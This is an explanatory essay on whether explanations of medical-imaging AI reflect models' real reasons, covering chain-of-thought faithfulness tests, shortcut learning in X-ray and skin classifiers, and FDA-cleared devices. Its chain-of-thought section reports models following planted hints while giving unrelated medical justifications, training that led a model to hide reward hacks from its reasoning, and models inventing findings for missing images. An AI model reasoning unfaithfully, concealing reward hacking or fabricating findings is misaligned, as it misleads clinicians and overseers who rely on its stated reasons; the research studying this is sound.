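Suppose two classifiers both give the example X-ray a score of 0.91, one because of the lung edge and the other because of the drain. A language model that receives only the X-ray and the score has the same input in both cases, so it will write much the same justification for both, and that justification will be wrong for at least one of them. The language model has no access to either classifier's weights or activations, so its text is closer to a second opinion on the X-ray than to an explanation of the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) surveys the growing use of language models to explain other models and warns that post-hoc accounts in general may not match the real reasons for a prediction.

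Developers can give the language model that writes the explanation more information. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, built a pipeline around classifiers that sort brain MRI scans into three types of tumour. Grad-CAM or one of its variants produces a heat map, and a threshold turns the map into an outline. The software lays the outline over a standard brain atlas to identify the structures inside it, then writes their names, the tumour type and the classifier's confidence to a file. A language model turns the file into a report in the style of a radiologist.

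This text carries some information about the classifier, but only what was in the heat map. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, and a percentile threshold keeps some pixels however faint or scattered the map is. The report can therefore name a precise structure even when the classifier didn't rely on any particular location. The language model may also add details that aren't in the file. If the file contains "meningioma" and "left frontal lobe", it could describe a uniformly bright mass because textbooks describe meningiomas that way. Nguezet and colleagues compared three language models on vocabulary variety, coherence and readability, but a false report can score well on all three.

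ChatCAD, an earlier system, lets users ask a language model follow-up questions about the output of image-analysis models. When a user asks "why?", the language model generates more text from the same inputs.

### Planting a hint

The case for faithfulness is stronger for chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer. A language model generates one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the written reasoning can influence the answer. But the question and the image are still part of the input, so the model can also compute its answer directly from them and write reasoning that doesn't affect it.

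One way to test whether a written explanation is faithful is to add a hint to the prompt. Suppose a vision-language model answers "no" when a tester asks whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. The tester asks again with the same X-ray and adds the sentence "The referring doctor suspects a pneumothorax." This time the model writes that a pleural line is visible on the right and answers "yes". If the model gives stable answers to the original question, the added sentence must have caused the change, and an explanation that mentions only the pleural line omits that cause. If the answer stays at "no", the tester learns little about faithfulness, because the hint had no influence for the explanation to mention.

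In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added hints to 100 questions written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each hint named one option as correct. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, so it followed at least 29 of the 100 hints (80 minus 51) without mentioning them. Choosing an option because the user said it was correct may be mere obedience, but it is unfaithful to explain that choice with medical reasons instead.

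Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models needed the evidence they cited. Each reasoning step had to quote a phrase from the question, and the researchers blanked out these phrases one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than the hint test, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used them all. The researchers also report that removals corrected answers more often than they damaged them. But the correction rate covers only questions the model had first answered wrongly, and ChatGPT had eight of these. ChatGPT's overall accuracy fell by two percentage points.

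Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The report tracked reward hacks, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Such training also happens by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that it affected around 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. Likewise, if a medical developer penalized reasoning that mentions a patient's insurance status, the model might stop mentioning it but still be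 influenced by it.

### Changing a detail about the patient

Testers can also change details of the case. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the details listed as influential in a model's explanation with those that change its answer. One of its exam cases is about a 46-year-old unemployed woman with HIV who lives in a low-income neighbourhood and misses her medication every other day. If the model attributes its recommended treatment to the missed doses, but changing the neighbourhood alters the recommendation and changing how often she misses doses does not, the explanation is unfaithful even if it sounds sensible.

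There are four possible outcomes when a tester changes a detail.

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text takes up the new detail | Consistent with a faithful explanation | Also consistent, if the detail does not affect the right answer |
| Text ignores the new detail | The text leaves out something that affected the answer | Either the model did not process the detail or the detail did not matter |

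Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran this kind of test on 14 language models by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding or reversing its severity. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and the model kept reasoning about the acute form. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the written reasoning nor the answer changed in response to 72.9% of such edits.

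Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "largely decorative", but the 72.9% alone doesn't show that. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. The text also may not have needed to mention a new age that made no difference to the diagnosis. A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Meditron-7B had the lowest, at 26%, but it got only 24% of the questions right and changed its answer after 44% of the edits meant to matter.

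Their other two tests are more convincing. Deleting or corrupting reasoning steps left accuracy about the same, as did asking for the answer with no reasoning, so the models did not need the text they wrote to answer these exam questions. However, the open models in the study were small, and a model may depend on its written steps when a problem is too hard to answer directly.

Some studies use such edits to look for bias. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changes only the patient's pronouns and measures how similar GPT-4.1's reasoning remains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds race and sex to otherwise identical cases, and also asks the model for the smallest plausible change to the case that would alter its answer. Similar wording across patients suggests that a model's explanations are stable, but the model can still write the same unfaithful explanation for everyone.

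### Editing the reasoning itself

Medical vision-language models did better in a test that changed their own reasoning. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-Med and MedGemma yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A second language model then changed a single clinical detail in the tested model's reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal in size", so that the text implied the opposite answer. The tested model had to continue from the edited text as if it had written it.

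LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing any facts altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the models were responding to the clinical content. When the testers instead presented the edited text as outside evidence in the prompt, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%.

Bhowal and colleagues go too far in concluding that both models' reasoning can support clinical accountability because it shows readers what produced the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged about 11 words and MedGemma's about 30. A sentence like "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged" nearly answers the question of whether the heart is enlarged, so a model that follows it is only staying consistent with its own last sentence. The test also does not show that the sentence came from the image.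 In the version with outside evidence, replacing the image with a grey rectangle made both models follow the edited text more often.

The averages don't show how often the answers failed to follow a change of side, which matters in practice. When the edit concerned whether a finding was present, the answers followed it 86.0% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. When the edit swapped left and right, they followed it only 17.2% and 47.4% of the time, although these figures come from 29 and 38 questions. A model could therefore write "left" in its reasoning and still give an answer that fits the right side.

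### Taking the image away

Researchers test whether the text depends on the image by withholding the image or swapping it for another. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did both with questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They withheld the images from 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without them. For 40 questions, they replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

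| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 175 questions, with image | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| The same questions, without image | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| 40 questions, original image | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| The same questions, swapped image | 51.7 | 47.5 |

Guessing would score about 20% on the 175 questions, so both models were helped by the wording or by the questions having appeared in their training data. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer, which is what a hospital would want. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop after the image swap as a sign that the models rely on memorized pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 answered according to the new image about half the time. Some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

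Results on chest X-rays are similar. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but when the testers swapped in an X-ray with the opposite label, they kept about half of their originally correct answers. If such a model keeps its "yes" and adds "a pleural line is visible", it may be describing a finding that is not in the new X-ray. A medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, which was higher than the scores of two of the multimodal systems.

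Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six sets of questions. These figures overstate how well the models did without images because they include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores reduces that to about half. Exam questions also often describe the patient, and models can legitimately use that description. Their explanations are still a problem, because the models rarely acknowledged that they had no image. Instead, they described one and drew their answer from the description.

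### Invented findings

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and attached no image. On average, the tested models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt. Adding instructions typical of test software raised this rate to 90–100% for most models. The invented findings tended towards disease. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to interpret missing ECGs and skin photographs, its frequent diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If an image fails to upload in a hospital, the clinician may therefore receive a detailed, alarming report instead of an error message.

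More often, the model has the image but its text includes something the image doesn't show. A report generator learns from radiologists' reports, which often compare a scan with an earlier one, so it may write "unchanged since the previous examination" about a patient who has had no earlier scan. It can also get a real finding wrong, for example by putting it on the wrong side of the body.

Researchers usually count such errors by comparing the generated text with a radiologist's report. The crudest measures count shared words. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small right apical pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." If the generator writes the same text but with "left" instead of "right", it still matches six of the seven words, while the correct paraphrase "Thin rim of air above the right lung, with no fluid" matches only two.

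Other measures extract findings from both texts before comparing them. Precision is the share of the generated findings that the radiologist also reported, and recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the generator included. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the generator lists five findings, the radiologist listed four, and three match, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. Precision falls when the generator invents findings, and recall falls when it omits them. The scores also depend on what the extraction software records. CheXbert, a widely used tool, assigns 14 labels such as "pneumothorax: present", so it would give the report with the wrong side a perfect score. RadGraph also extracts the location of each finding, so it can detect the error. This is useful because LLaVA-Med and MedGemma tracked left and right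 poorly.

All these measures test whether the text is correct, not whether it faithfully reports the model's reasons. The language model that Asadi and colleagues trained without images wrote explanations close to the reference ones, so it could do well on a comparison with reference text.

### Tying sentences to the image

Some systems link each statement to a place in the image. The model may draw a box for each finding, or the software may display a heat map beside the text. Nguezet and colleagues describe RadFormer, a gallbladder cancer model that produces written justifications aligned with regions of the image. These links save the reader time, because "a pleural line is visible" is much easier to check with a box around the line.

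A model can learn to draw boxes the same way it learns to write sentences, by imitating examples, so a plausible box does not prove that the sentence came from that region. A heat map beside the text may not show what the model used either. Agreement between text and map is most informative when separate processes produce them. In the brain tumour pipeline, the software derives the text's locations from the map, so the two would agree even if both were wrong.

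A better test is to cover the region the explanation describes and run the model again. If "a pleural line is visible on the right" remains in the explanation after the top of the right lung is covered, the sentence did not depend on that part of the image. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-rays with clinicians' written reasoning and records of their visual attention, includes a test of this kind on 300 X-rays. The researchers blacked out the region relevant to each disease and, in separate tests, blurred or withheld the images. They also recorded whether the models recognized that poor image quality affected their reasoning. For a pneumothorax, though, a black patch at the top of the lung could look like more trapped air.

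### Text that the reader can check

Defenders of written explanations can reply that a clinician does not need to know where a sentence came from. A mathematician can accept a proof without knowing how its author found it, because the mathematician can check each step. Similarly, a radiologist who reads "a pleural line is visible on the right" can look at the right lung. If the line is there, the radiologist has been directed to real evidence, and if it is not, the radiologist has a reason to distrust the output. Gu and colleagues audited explanations by hand in this way and found correct answers that rested on invented visual details.

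This is a good argument for short, specific statements about visible findings, and it doesn't depend on the model's internals. It is much weaker for a sentence like "the overall pattern suggests a high risk", which gives the reader nothing to look for. It also depends on the reader. An emergency doctor who cannot make out a faint pleural line may accept the statement because they cannot check it, and fluent text can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Only reader studies can settle whether radiologists make better decisions with such text than with a heat map or a bare score.

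A radiologist who checks the explanation against the image also cannot tell what the explanation leaves out. If the score of 0.91 came from the chest drain but the pleural line is also visible, the radiologist will confirm the sentence and trust the model more. The diagnosis is right for this patient, so no harm follows, but the model may miss a pneumothorax in a later patient who has no drain.

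## Can explanations expose a model that relies on the wrong cues?

A radiologist who reads one X-ray at a time can hardly notice that a network relies on chest drains. Developers and auditors have a better chance, because they can run the network on thousands of images, alter those images and test it at other hospitals. In two of the best-known cases, tests other than explanations provided most of the evidence of a shortcut, though researchers often present explanations as a way to expose shortcuts.

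### The pneumonia network that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a copy of CheXNet on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true figure there could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89.

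In the training data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network that recognizes the hospital can rank many patients correctly without detecting any pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Recognizing the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one, and there the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

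To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

None of this required an explanation of the pneumonia network. The study's heat maps explain a different network, trained to identify the hospital, which was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its maps were especially strong in the corners and on the metal token that marks left or right. But on average, 36 of a map's 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital. The maps show cues that the pneumonia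 network could have used, but they don't show whether it used them.

Another neural network identified without error whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The researchers learned why only by manually reviewing the X-rays. The emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, and the archive stored their images with black and white reversed.

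### COVID-19 models that used markers and positioning

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that networks might use differences between data sources as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, developers often took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The team trained networks on a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They trained others on X-rays from a single Spanish region, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

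Both kinds of network had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each kind on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one and 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks and a stricter definition of a positive X-ray did not close the gap.

The external test showed that something was wrong but not what, so the team looked for the cause with saliency maps, made with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, shoulders and the corners of the image. The team then checked these cues by editing X-rays. In one example, they swapped the markers on a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about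 one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four had a larger effect. The probability for the positive X-ray stayed at about 99%, so the marker was not the only cue.

The external test and the edits therefore contributed most to this discovery. The saliency maps helped the researchers decide what to edit, which is useful when an X-ray contains dozens of possible cues. One of the researchers, Joseph Janizek, warned in an Allen School (2021) article that a system may seem to work properly on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many. Other researchers found cues in COVID-19 data without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks trained to detect particular shortcuts and reported that sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in one popular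 dataset.

There is still a good argument for explanations, because an external test cannot detect a shortcut that works at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals they had not trained on. A COVID-19 model that relied on either could keep its accuracy at those hospitals. The chest drain is a similar shortcut, because hospitals everywhere use drains.

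### Counterfactual images

Saliency maps are poorly suited to cues that have no specific location, such as the colour balance of a photograph. A counterfactual image can show such a cue because the whole picture may change. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactuals to audit five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps, that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes.

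The auditors trained a separate image generator for each classifier. The generator receives a photograph and a target score, for example 0.75 for a mole that the classifier scores at 0.25, and produces an altered photograph. Training adjusts the generator to minimize, roughly,

(how artificial the image looks) + (how far its score is from the target) + 3 × (how badly the original can be recovered)

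The first term comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated photographs from real ones. The second comes from the classifier, whose weights stay fixed while its gradients are used to train the generator to make changes that move the score. The third requires the generator to turn the altered photograph back into the original, which discourages it from drawing an entirely different mole. An earlier version of the method gave this third term a weight of 100. The auditors lowered it to 3 so that people could see the changes, so the size of the changes depends partly on the auditors' choice.

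The main danger is that the generator adds changes that have nothing to do with the classifier. In the earlier version, the discriminator compared each generated photograph with real ones that had the target score. If high-scoring photographs often contained a ruler, the generator could learn to draw rulers even if the classifier ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues removed the reward for doing this by making the discriminator compare against all real photographs. They also compared a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph with each other instead of with the original, so any change the generator makes to every image appears in both and cancels out.

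Two dermatologists discarded images with visible artefacts, then examined the remaining pairs, made from 192 original photographs, without knowing which version was which. They first described the differences in their own words, and the team later turned these descriptions into a menu. Because the descriptions were open-ended, they could reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected beforehand.

Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for every classifier, and most classifiers associated it with melanoma, as dermatologists do. Some also responded to a blue-white veil. But the dermatologists noted differences in the surrounding skin too, including hair, brown spots, skin grooves and an overall pink tint. The same cue could make one classifier more likely to predict melanoma and another less likely.

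The pink tint is the best-supported of these findings because the team could test it without a generator. They shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. Making photographs pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. No comparable tool can add hair or skin grooves without changing anything else, so those findings depend on the generators.

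Generators can also merge cues that have different causes. The "malignant" versions often had darker surrounding skin, especially for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The classifier may give people with darker skin higher scores, or it may respond to poor lighting, and the counterfactuals cannot show which. Better image quality does not solve this problem. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactuals from real scans, but a realistic image can still contain changes that the classifier ignores.

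### Planting a shortcut on purpose

The skin audit cannot show how many shortcuts the dermatologists missed, because nobody knows everything the five classifiers rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by creating the shortcuts themselves. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

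A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to images of other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the chosen class. It counted as normal if no more than 10% changed. The researchers then tried TCAV, four saliency methods, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction.

The table gives results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. Each number is the similarity between a saliency map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

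| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps pointed to the tag when the network relied on it, but they largely did so even when the network did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A developer who trusted such a map could spend weeks trying to remove a fault that did not exist. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

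TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the results for the shortcut network did not differ significantly from those for the normal one. TCAV would therefore not reveal a model's reliance on hospital tags to a developer who had never thought to test for them.

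Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed networks from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
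|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that no method was effective for people without a warning is a little too harsh. Without a warning, people who had SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut network 3, one point below the normal one, while people without explanations rated both at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer may well release the network. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting it. The study also used images of dogs, so it does not show how well a radiologist would do with X-rays.

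Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is in the explanations even if people cannot see it. Using simple drawings of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on a planted shortcut and 100 that did not, and repeated this for each shortcut. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. On new networks, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heat maps and 80% to 89% when given influential training images.

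This is good evidence that explanations differ between the two kinds of network. It does not solve the developer's problem, though, because the classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the same shortcut it later had to detect, and building those networks requires already knowing the shortcut.

### Debugging by changing concepts

Thapa and colleagues use their concept bottleneck, which they attach to existing networks, to find and correct errors. Suppose the model labels an X-ray "edema" when the correct label is "consolidation". The software ranks the concepts by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score for "consolidation". It sets the top concept to 0 and then to 1. If neither changes the prediction, it tries all four combinations of the top two concepts, then all eight of the top three, and so on up to a limit. The first combination that produces the correct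 label is the explanation of the error.

The corrected concept scores then become extra training examples for the model's final layer. The gains were small. Accuracy stayed at 0.850 on the main ovarian ultrasound set, rose from 0.740 to 0.753 on the harder second set, and rose from 57% to 59% on chest X-rays.

The method mostly repairs errors that someone has already found. It needs the correct diagnosis to detect a wrong prediction, and it can attribute the error only to concepts on its list. That list came from clinical records and radiology reports, which would rarely mention a hospital tag or the colour balance. A changed prediction also doesn't show that a concept is spurious, because correcting a finding that the network missed has the same effect. An expert still has to decide whether the network relied on a spurious concept or missed a real finding.

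Among the listed concepts, the method can reveal something new, for example that the final layer gives a minor finding too much weight. But the image network stays frozen, so if the type of scanner influences the score for "fluid", retraining the final layer can only reduce the weight of "fluid" as a whole, including the part that reflects real fluid. Thapa and colleagues describe their system as protecting against scanner types and text annotations, but their evidence is case studies. A convincing test would be to plant a shortcut missing from the concept list, as Adebayo and colleagues might have done, and record whether the experts find it.

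## How much explanation do cleared imaging devices offer?

Most of the explanation methods described so far come from research papers, but a US hospital that wants AI for routine image reading generally buys a product with FDA clearance. Clearance is permission to market a device, usually because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) surveyed what these products show the clinician. It covered CAD software, a term that originally meant computer-aided detection and now also includes diagnosis and triage (sorting patients by urgency).

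They identified 140 clearances from January 2016 to October 2023 for 104 products, some of which were cleared more than once. They left out products that relied only on techniques older than deep learning. Two researchers independently read each product's public summary and recorded what the software outputs and whether it offers anything to support its prediction.

### Five types of device

The products differ in what they output and when the clinician sees it. The table shows what each type would do with the X-ray of the suspected pneumothorax.

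| Type | What it would do with the X-ray | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | Flag the X-ray so that a radiologist reads it sooner, without marking anything on it | 61 |
| Detection (CADe) | Mark the suspected pneumothorax while the radiologist reads the X-ray | 20 |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Give a score or category, without marking findings across the image | 23 with the two types below |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Mark the finding and give a score or category | |
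| Autonomous (CADa) | Interpret the X-ray without a clinician | |

McNamara and colleagues report that 59% of devices were for triage and 19% for detection, or 61 and 20 products respectively. The only autonomous devices were for detecting diabetic retinopathy.

A triage device gives less information than the "pneumothorax, 0.91" in the running example. It either flags the scan or doesn't, and under its FDA regulation, it does not mark the finding. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage devices, so none of them showed the radiologist where the suspected blood was. The 14 products for breast cancer included four of the five types.

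An alert without an explanation is easier to defend for triage than for diagnosis, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway and the alert only changes the order. But the order matters if the software relies on a shortcut. The pneumothorax network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, for example, would tend to rank patients without a chest drain lower, even though they are in the most danger. Explaining the network's alerts would not help these patients, because it would not issue alerts for them.

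Most products in the survey offered no explanation, largely because triage devices don't offer any. At most 43 products, or 41%, offered one. Most of these showed a location, for example with a box or a heat map. Five products described findings in words (calling a lesion "round", for instance), five gave measurements such as a lesion's size, and one displayed similar reference cases. None used counterfactual images.

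### When the box is the product

These figures depend on counting a box around a finding as an explanation. McNamara and colleagues distinguish a device's core prediction from outputs that support it, such as the location of bleeding when software predicts that a head scan shows bleeding. A detection device's box has no separate prediction to support, because the box is the prediction. McNamara and colleagues also treat it as a prediction when they classify detection devices as making yes-or-no predictions about individual lesions. They therefore count the same box as both the output and the explanation.

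A recent example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it uses a foundation model to detect and localise suspected abnormalities. Like a heat map, its output shows the radiologist where to look but not what the model responded to there.

Lotter's team later published a taxonomy of AI devices that fits this stricter view. According to AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, it treats measuring and localising features as a device function, part of what the product is for. By that standard, the count would exclude measurements as well as boxes.

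| What counts as an explanation | Products out of 104 |
|---|---|
| Marks, words, measurements or similar cases | At most 43 |
| Words, measurements or similar cases | At most 11 |
| Words or similar cases | At most 6 |
| Counterfactual images | 0 |

The last three rows follow from the survey's counts for each kind of explanation, and the totals are upper limits because one product can offer several kinds.

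Leaving out every mark is probably too strict. If a product gives a whole mammogram a cancer score and also marks a suspicious region, the mark gives the radiologist information that the score does not. A fairer count would leave out only the boxes of the 20 detection devices, which gives at most 23 products, plus any detection devices that add words or measurements.

None of these counts measures faithfulness. McNamara and colleagues classified explanations by what appears on the screen, so a box that a detector computes falls into the same category as a heat map that other software generates afterwards. Their totals don't show how many products use saliency maps, or whether any manufacturer tested them. Similarly, the word "round" could describe a concept that feeds into a cancer score, as in a bottleneck model, or a separate label with no effect on the score. The broad definition is reasonable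 for studying what a radiologist can check against the image, but it is of little use for learning why a model gave its score.

### The FDA list in 2026

The number of devices has grown quickly since the survey. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed the October 2026 version of the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. The list had 1,614 entries with decisions up to the end of June, and 1,230 of them (76.2%) were for radiology. The FDA authorised 18 devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

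Each entry is a single authorisation, so a new version of the same software can add another entry. The company Aidoc, for example, had 35 entries under six product names, mostly successive clearances of its triage software. After merging such repeats, Alshahrani estimated that the list contained 1,195 distinct devices, 878 of them in radiology (73.5%). The list is also incomplete, because the FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms.

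The categories that McNamara and colleagues surveyed make up less than half of this list. They left out two codes for general image-processing software, which account for 466 entries. Another 399 entries are for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. AI in a scanner typically reduces noise, reconstructs the image or positions the patient, so there is often no diagnosis to explain. Alshahrani suggests that users may be less aware of this kind of AI than of separate software, though nobody has studied this directly.

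Triage software has also continued to grow in number. In 2018 the FDA authorised a product that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blockage of a large brain artery, and created a new product code for it. By mid-2026, 27 manufacturers had obtained 85 further clearances under that code. Later manufacturers could compare their products with earlier ones to obtain clearance, which probably helped alert-only products spread. No one seems to have repeated McNamara and colleagues' count of explanations for devices cleared after October 2023, so the current share of devices that offer them is unknown.

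### Software that drafts reports

Written explanations could become much more common if the FDA clears software that drafts radiology reports. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, writes that as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Outsiders cannot easily check this from the FDA's list because none of its six fields identifies the kind of model. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices built on foundation models, including language models.

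At least two companies are developing products that draft radiology reports. Aidoc's First Read analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that it would cover more than 100 findings. Harrison.ai's software also takes in the patient's clinical history and earlier images and reports.

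Both products have a Breakthrough Device Designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the device. Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), notes that only 16% of devices with this designation have received marketing authorisation, and that its drafting software is still for investigational use only. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate generative devices.

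Harrison.ai reports that its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 types of urgent or otherwise actionable finding. The result is promising, but it does not show how often the drafts include abnormalities that are not there. Access to earlier scans should at least make invented comparisons with them less likely.

A draft report, like a box, is hard to classify as either an explanation or the software's output. A sentence about a pleural line may look like the reason for the diagnosis that follows it, but both are part of the text the software is designed to produce. This software would probably count as offering an explanation in words under McNamara and colleagues' categories. A future survey could therefore find that explanations had become common even if clinicians knew no more about how the models reached their conclusions.

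### What outsiders can find out

A hospital that wants to examine a device before buying it will find little public information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had listed by 2023.

| Information | Summaries that included it |
|---|---|
| Size of the study sample | 46.7% |
| Locations of the study sites | 18.4% |
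| Any assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics of the participants | 4.5% |

The missing site locations matter because a network that relies on shortcuts, like Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, can look accurate when tested on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was only 300.

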